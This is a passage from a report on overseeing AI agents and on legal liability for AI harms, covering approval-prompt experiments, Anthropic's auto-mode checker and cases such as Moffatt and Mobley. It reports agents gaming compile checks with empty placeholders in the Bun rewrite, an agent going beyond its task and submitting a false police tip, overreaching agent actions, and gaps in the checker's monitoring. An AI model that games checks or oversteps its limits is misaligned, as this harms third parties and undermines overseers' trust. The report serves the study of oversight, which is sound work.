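Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. A modest bias in the experiment would not reverse a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%, but an independent team should repeat the study with people working on their own projects.

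Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that an AI model graded as seriously harmful and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different work.

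### Do clearer requests or standing rules help?

People did better in an experiment that described each action in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, including 11 that were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 that went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

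Participants in one group approved or refused each action themselves. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. Participants in the third group first set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Arrangement | Participants | Overreaching actions approved when shown | Overreaching actions that went ahead |
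|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| Automated review first | 44 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| User-written rules | 35 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) | 148 of 245 (60.4%) |

The rules failed mainly because people rarely used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. Only 15 of these actions went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants still reported high control under all three arrangements, so a bank should not treat its engineers' sense of control as evidence that oversight works.

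The second group's results matter for designing automated checkers. The model correctly identified every overreaching action, but nearly half went ahead because it referred them to a person instead of blocking them. The prompts described the actions neutrally and did not recommend a decision. A warning might have helped, but the experiment did not test one.

Going beyond the task is not always harmful, though. Thirty of the 34 people who reviewed every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would want. Excluding the airport call, this group approved 66 of 204 overreaching actions, or 32%. Only seven people let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling.

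The experiment has other limits. Participants spent about 11 minutes on it and had no real money or data at risk. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, although the result was similar without them. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group did reliably worse than only one other group, the one that approved every action.

Even so, people with no software background refused about 60% of overreaching actions, while Anthropic's professional testers refused about 14% of dangerous commands. Some of this difference may be due to the plain descriptions, the small number of prompts, or the high share of overreaching actions, which made up more than a third of the total.

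Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of the description more directly. Their 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The researchers varied how much the approval screen showed:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
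| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but it is less certain that stating the combined effect works better than showing a log. After statistical adjustment, the screen that stated the combined effect led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

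Better screens also take longer to read. At these speeds, the bank's engineer would spend about 16 minutes on her 60 approvals with the basic screen and 33 minutes with the most detailed one. She would probably not read the sixtieth screen as carefully as the first. The bank therefore needs to show her fewer screens as well as better ones.

### What happens when approval fails?

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. They found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports involved both.

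Other failures were more common. The AI model contributed to 168 reports, for example by pursuing the wrong goal or ignoring an instruction. Weak safeguards in the software around the model contributed to 218. One common safeguard blocks particular commands, but an agent can often delete a file with a command that isn't blocked.

Users could not fully recover from the damage in 40% of the cases where the reports included this information. Checking the agent's work at the end of the day would have come too late for these users.

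These figures don't measure how often agents damage files or how often approval prevents it, because users who lose files are probably more likely to post about it than users who refuse to approve a bad deletion. An AI agent also did much of the labelling, though the researchers reviewed its work.

Zhong and colleagues propose making actions reversible so that users have fewer to approve. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. It shows which files the agent has changed, so the user can review the result once instead of interpreting dozens of commands. The agent can see the effects too, and in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, it noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject it.

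This approach would suit the bank's engineer, who could let the agent work and then review the final changes. It would not help with a letter the agent had already emailed or a password it had already read, so the bank would still need to control those actions before they happened.

### Who read the million lines of code?

Reviewing only the final result becomes impractical if an agent produces too much to read. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used agents in May 2026 to convert Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The agents converted 535,496 lines in 11 days, and the change added more than a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need more than 2,000 hours to read the added lines once, but 11 days contain only 264 hours.

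Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then read the resulting guide and a table of rules for managing memory. He had the agents translate three files before he let them attempt all 1,448. After that he monitored their output for faults and changed their instructions when something went wrong.

At least two other AI agents reviewed each change. They received the new code without its author's reasoning, along with instructions to find faults in it. They caught some errors in code that compiled and looked plausible, including one that would have released the same memory twice.

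The final check was Bun's existing test suite, which has about a million assertions, or individual checks that the program behaves as expected. The suite was written in a third language, TypeScript, so it could test both the old and new versions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the initial translation took about two days. Much of the remaining time was spent getting the code to compile and pass the tests.

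Human supervision still mattered. When Sumner told the agents to make the code compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. He noticed suspiciously long comments defending such workarounds and told the AI reviewers to reject any code that needed such a comment. Correcting the instructions let him fix a whole class of errors much faster than he could have line by line.

The new version has been running inside Claude Code since 17 June 2026, and "barely anyone noticed", according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). This is good evidence that one person can supervise a very large change without reading most of it. But it is a single success, and the engineer who reported it works for Anthropic and had early access to its model.

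The project was also unusually easy to check because the new program was supposed to do exactly what the old one did, and thousands of tests already covered that behaviour. The bank has no comparable test of whether each refusal letter is right. Even in software, tests can miss faults that nobody thought to test for, and AI reviewers built on the same model as the AI that wrote the code may miss the same faults it does.

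For an organisation with a duty of human review, it matters what the person has to review. In the Bun project, for example, Sumner reviewed the method and samples of the output. That would not have met a contractual requirement for a person to approve every change, however good the result.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at supervising them. People who delegate their work get less practice at it and lose track of what the system is doing. They then rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an "irony of automation" that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

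The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make users check even less. This could happen without any developer intending it, but the paper gives no evidence that it has.

The claim combines a short-term loss of attention with a long-term loss of skill, and the evidence for the two is very different. Anthropic's study supports the first, since testers who had already seen many prompts refused fewer dangerous commands. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 software practitioners answered questions about permission requests and could choose several answers:

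- 47.7% said they read requests carefully;
- 33.6% said they skim them;
- 20.6% said they approve by default;
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

People may overstate how careful they are, so actual oversight could be weaker than they report. Nearly a third of respondents said they reduced their oversight after an agent had proved reliable, which can be a sensible use of their time rather than a sign of fatigue. Deadlines can also reduce oversight, and one interviewee described reading nothing when he had three hours to deliver a piece of work.

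The evidence for a long-term loss of skill is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other kinds of automation, studies of people using chatbots, and developers' accounts of their own experience. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is not the same as supervising an agent. The Polish colonoscopy study measured doctors' performance at work, but it did not involve agents either. It found that after clinics introduced AI, their doctors found fewer growths when working without it than they had before.

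The claim that overseeing agents erodes engineers' skill is plausible but unproven, and no one has tested it directly. A direct test would follow two groups of similar engineers for perhaps six months, with one group mainly supervising agents and the other writing most of its own code. Both groups would then look for the same planted faults without AI.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to approve one step of a plan already under way. This explains why agents are harder to oversee, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary but point out that a tired user may not read them.

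Its suggested remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and errors planted to test reviewers. It warns that measuring reviewers this way is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge their performance.

Another suggestion is that the overseer should be someone who doesn't benefit from an approval. At the bank, a colleague with no stake in the engineer's deadline could approve the few actions that might damage live systems. This deals directly with the conflict between doing the work and overseeing it, but having a colleague review all 60 requests would be far too expensive.

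### Can an automated checker count as human oversight?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the checker as "a substitute for a human approver". Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, go ahead without a check. For other actions, an AI model first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reviews anything flagged more carefully. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

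In tests reported in that account, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were in the test because an employee had refused them, so on those the checker could not do better than the employee.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might tell the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change). That doesn't necessarily authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, but the checker could treat it as permission. Outside testers who attacked the checker also found weaknesses, which Anthropic reduced but did not eliminate.

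Whether such a checker can satisfy a duty of oversight depends on what the duty requires a person to do. The wording of the main contracts and laws suggests these answers:

| Duty | Is a checker enough by itself? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy, for high-risk recommendations | No. A qualified person must review each one, apart from the listed exceptions. |
| OpenAI's usage policy, for high-stakes actions | No. It requires human review. |
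| OpenAI's service terms, for agents | Probably not. The user must provide oversight suited to the task, but a checker could form part of it. |
| Microsoft's code of conduct | No. It requires appropriate human oversight, which a checker could support. |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | No. Competent people must oversee the system, but they need not approve every action. |
| GDPR Article 22, for significant decisions about people | No. A second AI system does not make a decision any less automated. |

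The bank could therefore use a checker for its coding agent and still provide human oversight, for example by having an engineer set the limits, deal with blocked actions and inspect the finished work. It could not use a checker to replace the loan officer who reviews refusals. The checker would not be good at that job either, because Anthropic designed it to stop actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own systems. A letter that gives the applicant's income as £2,300 instead of £3,200 fits none of these categories, so the bank would have to add a rule for the checker to catch it.

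Requiring human approval may satisfy a contract without making the system safer. In Anthropic's experiment, requiring a person to click "approve" would have stopped about one in seven dangerous commands. The automated checker stopped almost nine in ten, but it would not have met a requirement for human approval. Where the law allows it, it is probably safer to let the checker handle frequent technical actions, blocking the dangerous ones, and have people review the rest.

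Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Its experiment suggests that an ordinary approval prompt would add little, since testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the checker had allowed. Reviewers need a small number of requests, a clear explanation of what each action will change, and enough time to check it.

Claude Code also returns to manual approval if the checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This brings in a person when something is probably going wrong, but they may have stopped paying attention hours ago. The prompt would need to show what the agent tried to do, or they might approve the next action just so the agent can continue.

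### A false tip to the police

An organisation can also let an agent act freely and examine its records later. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% of practitioners said they check the result once the agent has finished. Such a check can come late, as it did in an incident during Anthropic's own testing.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later.

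The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage to the investigation. But the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and stressed that such cases involve real victims and grieving families. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes another incident, in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

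Anthropic built the model and was running the test, so it was better placed than most customers to notice the problem. A delay like this could do much more harm in a business that repeats the same action every day. If the bank's agent sent 50 wrong letters a day, it would send 4,050 in 81 days. Some applicants would have missed out on buying a house by the time anyone read the log.

Monitoring can work for actions that the organisation can reverse, provided someone checks in time. For anything that leaves the organisation, a control outside the agent is safer. A test environment can block all form submissions to real websites. The bank could let its agent draft any number of letters but set the mail system to hold each refusal letter until a loan officer approves it.

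## Who answers when a tested and reviewed system causes harm?

Suppose a retailer buys a CV-screening tool from a software firm, which built it on OpenAI's model. The retailer and the software firm both tested the tool, and a recruiter approves every rejection. A 58-year-old who ran a shop for six years applies for a job. The tool gives her a low score because it favours recent qualifications, and the recruiter, who has 200 CVs to review that afternoon, approves the rejection. The same thing happens to hundreds of other older candidates.

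Who pays depends on three legal relationships:

| Relationship | In the example | What governs it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer and injured person | The retailer and the candidate | Mainly the law on discrimination, negligence and data protection |
| Provider and injured person | The software firm or OpenAI, and the candidate | The same laws where they extend to suppliers, and product liability |
| Provider and deployer | OpenAI and the software firm; the software firm and the retailer | Their contracts |

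The candidate didn't sign any of the contracts, so they normally can't take away her rights, but they can determine which company ultimately bears the cost.

### The deployer and the injured person

The candidate's most direct claim is against the retailer. In the EU, the UK and the US, an employer can be liable for a selection method that disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended that effect, unless the employer can justify the method. The retailer might reply that it did not build the tool.

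Air Canada tried a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website said passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the website said the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, flew, and then applied for the reduced fare, which Air Canada refused.

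Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's wrong statement. Air Canada could not explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. It had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

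By the same reasoning, a bank would be responsible if its assistant wrongly told an applicant that her fixed-term income did not count. She would still have to prove a loss, such as the extra interest on a loan from another lender. *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether thorough testing would have been a defence.

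Courts have been stricter with lawyers, who vouch for a document by signing it. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were made up. He said he had used ChatGPT to improve his writing and did not know it would add citations. The court held that lawyers must personally read and verify every authority they cite.

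Checks can be missed when work passes between organisations, as happened in *Lacey v. State Farm* (May 2025). A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to draft an outline and sent it to lawyers at a second firm, who put the material into a brief without knowing where it came from. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and about nine of the 27 were wrong. A court-appointed official ordered the firms to pay $31,100. Each firm might have assumed that the other had checked the citations, just as the retailer might assume that the software firm had tested for age bias.

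Sometimes the deployer settles without going to court. In 2025, Deloitte Australia delivered a report to the government on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The fee was about A$440,000. A university researcher noticed that the report cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed in it that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. It maintained that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. The department had licensed the AI tool and hosted it on its own cloud account, but Deloitte was still answerable for the errors because it had sold the report as its own work.

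### Can the candidate sue the tool's supplier?

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software, and says they all rejected him. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He is suing Workday, not the employers, in federal court in San Francisco.

American anti-discrimination statutes mainly bind employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She distinguished Workday, whose software allegedly took part in the decision, from the supplier of a spreadsheet that filters applicants exactly as the employer instructs.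 She reasoned that if delegation removed liability, employers could escape the law by handing their hiring to someone else.

Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the court has said the claim against Workday covers what Workday's own AI does, but not screening by criteria that an employer chose. If the software firm's tool ranks recent qualifications higher without being set to, the candidate may have a claim against the firm. If the retailer set the tool to exclude anyone who left school before 1990, her claim is against the retailer. Responsibility is harder to assign if the retailer asks for "up-to-date retail skills" and the model treats an early graduation date as a sign that a candidate lacks them.

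The case has grown since 2024. In May 2025, the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. In June 2026, it ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called that argument "odd" and said it would perversely expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

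The claims that Workday's tools discriminate are unproven, and the next important hearing, on whether the applicants can sue as a full class, is on 9 March 2027. The applicants may struggle to get evidence. Strydom reports that the court refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belongs to the employers and Workday is not free to access their accounts. Someone trying to prove age bias across many employers may therefore have to ask each employer for its records.

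### Claims against the makers of models

OpenAI is further from the hiring decision than the software firm. It knew nothing about the vacancy, and the retailer delegated no part of its hiring to OpenAI. The rulings in *Mobley* do not address a company like this, but courts have held or suggested in other kinds of cases that a model's maker can be responsible for what the model produces.

The clearest reasoning on who is responsible comes from a copyright case. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for what they made the chatbot produce. The court disagreed because the users had typed only simple requests, while OpenAI had chosen the training data and built and run the model. By this reasoning, a user who had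 worked hard to extract the lyrics might have been responsible instead. OpenAI could appeal the ruling.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective. The component claim matters most to companies like OpenAI because it would let an injured person sue the maker of a model inside someone else's product.

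### Product liability in the EU from 9 December 2026

The European Union has adopted a similar rule on components. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, if a defective component makes a product defective, the manufacturers of both can be liable. The directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new text expressly includes software, and its recitals treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes.

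Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that arise while the product is under their control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. Januschewsky (2026) warns in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, that a faulty update or a missing security update can trigger liability. This matters for AI tools because providers often change them after sale.

Under the directive, a patient harmed by a wrong dose from an AI-controlled insulin pump could claim compensation from the pump's manufacturer and, if the AI component was defective, from that component's developer too. If technical complexity made it excessively difficult for her to prove the defect or that it caused her injury, a court could accept proof that the defect or the causal link was likely. Neither company could use a contract to limit what it owed her.

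The directive would not help the rejected job candidate, however, because it covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. Its recitals state that discrimination and purely financial loss do not by themselves give rise to a claim, so a bank's wrong refusal of a loan is also outside it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise states that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

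A deployer does not become a manufacturer merely by using a tool. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who uses ChatGPT to draft client letters. The adviser puts no product on the market, but she answers for mistakes in her letters under the ordinary rules. She could become liable as a manufacturer if she sold the tool under her own name, or substantially modified someone else's software and supplied it to others.

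The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and every member state was supposed to have them in national law by 9 December. In about August, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed the law, on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Januschewsky found that Austria had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

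If a member state is late in putting the EU directive into national law, injured people generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company until it does. Courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not allow them to treat software as a product.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in claims that product liability does not cover, possibly including the job candidate's. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt. But in October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers disagree about reviving such rules.

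### When a customer becomes the provider

The EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems much heavier duties than deployers, and a customer can move from one role to the other without meaning to. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently;
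- substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The retailer would take on a provider's duties, including testing before launch, if it put its own name on the screening tool. The same would apply if it retrained the tool on its own past hiring decisions, which would probably be a substantial modification if the software firm had not planned for it. It would also apply if the retailer used a general office assistant to rank job applicants.

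The company that first supplied the system then stops being the provider of that version. But it must still disclose known faults, give access for testing, and hand over enough technical documentation for its customer to assess compliance. If the software firm knew that the tool scored older applicants lower, it would have to tell the retailer.

A company that builds a new system directly on a model, as the software firm does here, usually counts as the system's provider even without Article 25, because the Act already treats whoever develops a system and offers it under their own name as the provider. OpenAI would be the firm's supplier, and another paragraph of Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. That paragraph exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.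 CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think-tank paper, cautions that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act.

### Can a provider exclude high-risk uses in its terms?

A clear ban on high-risk uses releases a provider from this duty to cooperate, so providers have an incentive to add one to their terms of service and sell to recruiters anyway.

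DLA Piper (2026) sets out an argument that the provider would not need the ban on high-risk uses. On this argument, the user of a general-purpose system defines its purpose by deciding what to do with it, and may take on the provider's obligations if that purpose is high-risk. The European Commission's stricter draft guidelines treat a system sold for almost any purpose as high-risk unless the provider consistently rules out high-risk uses.

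Under the draft, banning a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote that use. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. For example, a software firm whose terms prohibit recruitment but whose website shows a manager sorting CVs with its software would still be the provider of a high-risk system.

If the provider instead consistently rules out recruitment and the retailer uses the system for it anyway, the retailer becomes the provider, breaches its contract and has no right to the documentation. That seems reasonable for a customer who ignored a plain warning, but it leaves job candidates dependent on a company that may not know how the system works.

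The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. The duties for high-risk recruitment systems start in December 2027, so no court has enforced them yet. Article 25 will then determine who must comply and whom a regulator can fine, but it does not itself entitle the candidate to compensation.

### What the companies owe each other

Suppose 100 older candidates sue the retailer and win £6,000 each. The retailer pays £600,000 and wants the money back from the software firm, which in turn wants it from OpenAI. Their contracts will largely decide whether they succeed. Such contracts normally contain three kinds of clause:

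- A disclaimer states what the supplier does not promise.
- A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other.
- An indemnity obliges one party to cover the other's losses from a third party's claim.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's general agreement has all three. OpenAI promises that its services will broadly match their documentation, but otherwise supplies them "as is", with no promise that their output will be accurate. A biased score would therefore be a breach only if it contradicted the documentation. If the software firm did prove a breach, it could usually recover no more than it had paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months. At £5,000 a month, that is £60,000, or a tenth of the candidates' award. Neither side can usually claim lost profits or other indirect losses. That exclusion was still in the terms on 19 August 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business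 Terms*.

The cap applies to both sides, but not to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or indemnities. OpenAI indemnifies the customer against claims that its services infringe intellectual property, while the customer indemnifies OpenAI against any claim related to the customer's application, its content, or its use of the services in breach of the agreement. If the candidates sued OpenAI as well as the retailer, the software firm would have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, without limit. A firm that skipped the human review that OpenAI's policies require would also lose its protection against claims for indirect losses.

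National law can override some of these terms. In the UK, for example, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and a court can strike out other limits in standard terms if they are unreasonable. Large customers may negotiate better terms than the published ones.

#### OpenAI's indemnity for output

OpenAI's service terms of 13 November 2026 extend its indemnity to claims that the output of its API infringes someone's intellectual property. The protection does not apply if:

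1. the customer or its users knew, or should have known, that the output was infringing or likely to be;
2. they disabled, ignored or did not use the relevant citation, filtering or safety features;
3. somebody modified the output, or used it in combination with products that OpenAI did not provide;
4. they had no right to use the input or the files with which they retrained the model;
5. the claim concerns trademarks and arises from using the output in trade;
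6. the output comes from a third party's content.

The third exclusion could apply broadly, because almost every customer combines the output with its own software. Read literally, the terms could also leave a customer who reviews the output with less protection than one who publishes it unread. A reviewer who corrects a paragraph has modified it, and one who notices a suspicious resemblance may give the customer knowledge of a likely infringement. A court might read the terms more narrowly, for instance by asking whether the modification caused the infringement.

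None of this would help the retailer, since the candidates are complaining about discrimination and not about copyright.

#### Microsoft's copyright commitment

Microsoft promises to defend customers against some copyright claims over AI output, but customers who can configure an application's safety settings are protected only if they meet the requirements in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. Every such application must give the model standing instructions to avoid infringing copyright. Customers must also test whether the application reproduces other people's material, deal with any significant and continuing reproduction they find, and keep a report of the results and remedies.

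Further conditions depend on the use. A writing assistant on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service must use two filters, one that blocks known protected text and one that blocks attempts to bypass the safeguards. A coding assistant may label protected code instead of blocking it, but the customer must then comply with any licence cited in the label. When Microsoft adds a condition for an existing service, customers normally have six months to meet it.

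A customer that asks Microsoft to defend a claim must show that it met all the conditions and must hand over the test report. A software firm that tested its product thoroughly but deleted the results could therefore lose the protection. The commitment gives customers a financial reason to test, which the general duty in Microsoft's code of conduct does not. But that reason applies only to tests for copied material, so a firm could meet every condition without checking whether its tool treats older candidates fairly.

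#### Who does what, by type of service

Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* describes AI risk as a shared responsibility that shifts with the type of service:

| Service | Microsoft's part | Customer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure: rented computing power | Securing the underlying cloud | The model, the application, its safety systems and, where applicable, its infrastructure |
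| Platform: tools for building an application on a model | Running and securing the platform; a share in the model's design, tuning and integration | Choosing the model, writing its instructions, building the application and its safety systems |
| Finished software, such as Copilot | The whole application, including its safety systems | Training staff, controlling access, setting rules for use and making sure people review the output |

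The customer is responsible for less as Microsoft supplies more of the system, but it always remains responsible for reviewing the outputs. The retailer can use this division to plan for the tasks that nobody else will do, but the division does not bind the candidate. If she proves that the retailer discriminated against her, the retailer can't defend itself by saying that the table assigns the faulty part to Microsoft.

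### Does proof of testing and review reduce liability?

Testing and review help a company most when the case depends on whether it took reasonable care. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (May 2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's libel claim after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. The court relied partly on the fact that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. It also relied on OpenAI's warnings that its output could be wrong and on its efforts to reduce errors, and found no evidence of negligence.

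Precautions also protected an employer in *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025). A lawyer at the American firm Butler Snow had added citations from ChatGPT to two court filings without checking them, and they were false. A federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded him and two colleagues and removed them from the case. Relying on someone else's work did not excuse the colleagues, who had put their names to the filings without verifying the citations. The judge did not sanction the firm, which had a policy on AI and had responded quickly to the problem.

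Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable even if it was careful, though test results can help it show that its product was not defective. Many countries also let a manufacturer escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany keeps it with an exception for genetic engineering. The defence would rarely excuse a fault that a test on 300 ordinary cases would have exposed.

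In discrimination cases, a tool's effect on people matters more than the effort a company put into checking it. The retailer would gain little from proving that the tool was 95% accurate overall if the tool kept rejecting qualified older people. Comparing scores by age would help more, because the retailer could have corrected the problem before anyone applied. California's employment regulations make such testing relevant evidence. In Europe, people can claim damages from a company that breaks data-protection law, and the company avoids liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible.

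The recruiter's approval may not protect the supplier or the retailer. Judge Lin's reasoning in *Mobley* covered software that recommends candidates as well as software that rejects them, so a human's final decision does not automatically release the supplier. The approval also does not prove that the retailer took care. If the log shows that the recruiter approved 200 rejections at nine seconds each, the candidate's lawyer could use it as evidence that the review was careless.

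Records can therefore help the other side. Suppose a test in March showed that applicants over 50 scored lower, and the retailer launched the tool in April without changing it. The test report would show that the retailer knew about the problem. In American federal age-discrimination cases, a wilful violation can double the award of back pay. Keeping no records is also risky, because under the Product Liability Directive a court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence when ordered to. Reed Smith adds that many EU countries do not protect a company's communications with its in-house lawyers, so the retailer may have to disclose an email to them about whether to fix the age problem.

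These decisions leave open several questions that matter to the retailer. They do not set the share of errors a reviewer must catch for the review to count as reasonable care, or settle whether the maker of a general-purpose model is liable for discrimination by a hiring tool that another company built on it. They also do not test a deployer's defence that it ran a sound trial, kept a competent reviewer and still missed the error. Air Canada offered no such evidence, and the lawyers had not checked their citations at all.

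## Are customers the right party to carry these duties?

Contracts and laws make customers responsible for much of the testing and review that should prevent wrong refusals. Courts decide who pays for a wrong refusal, but usually long after that work should have been done. Customers are well placed to do some of it, such as checking answers against their own rules, but badly placed to find faults in the model itself.

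### The case for customers

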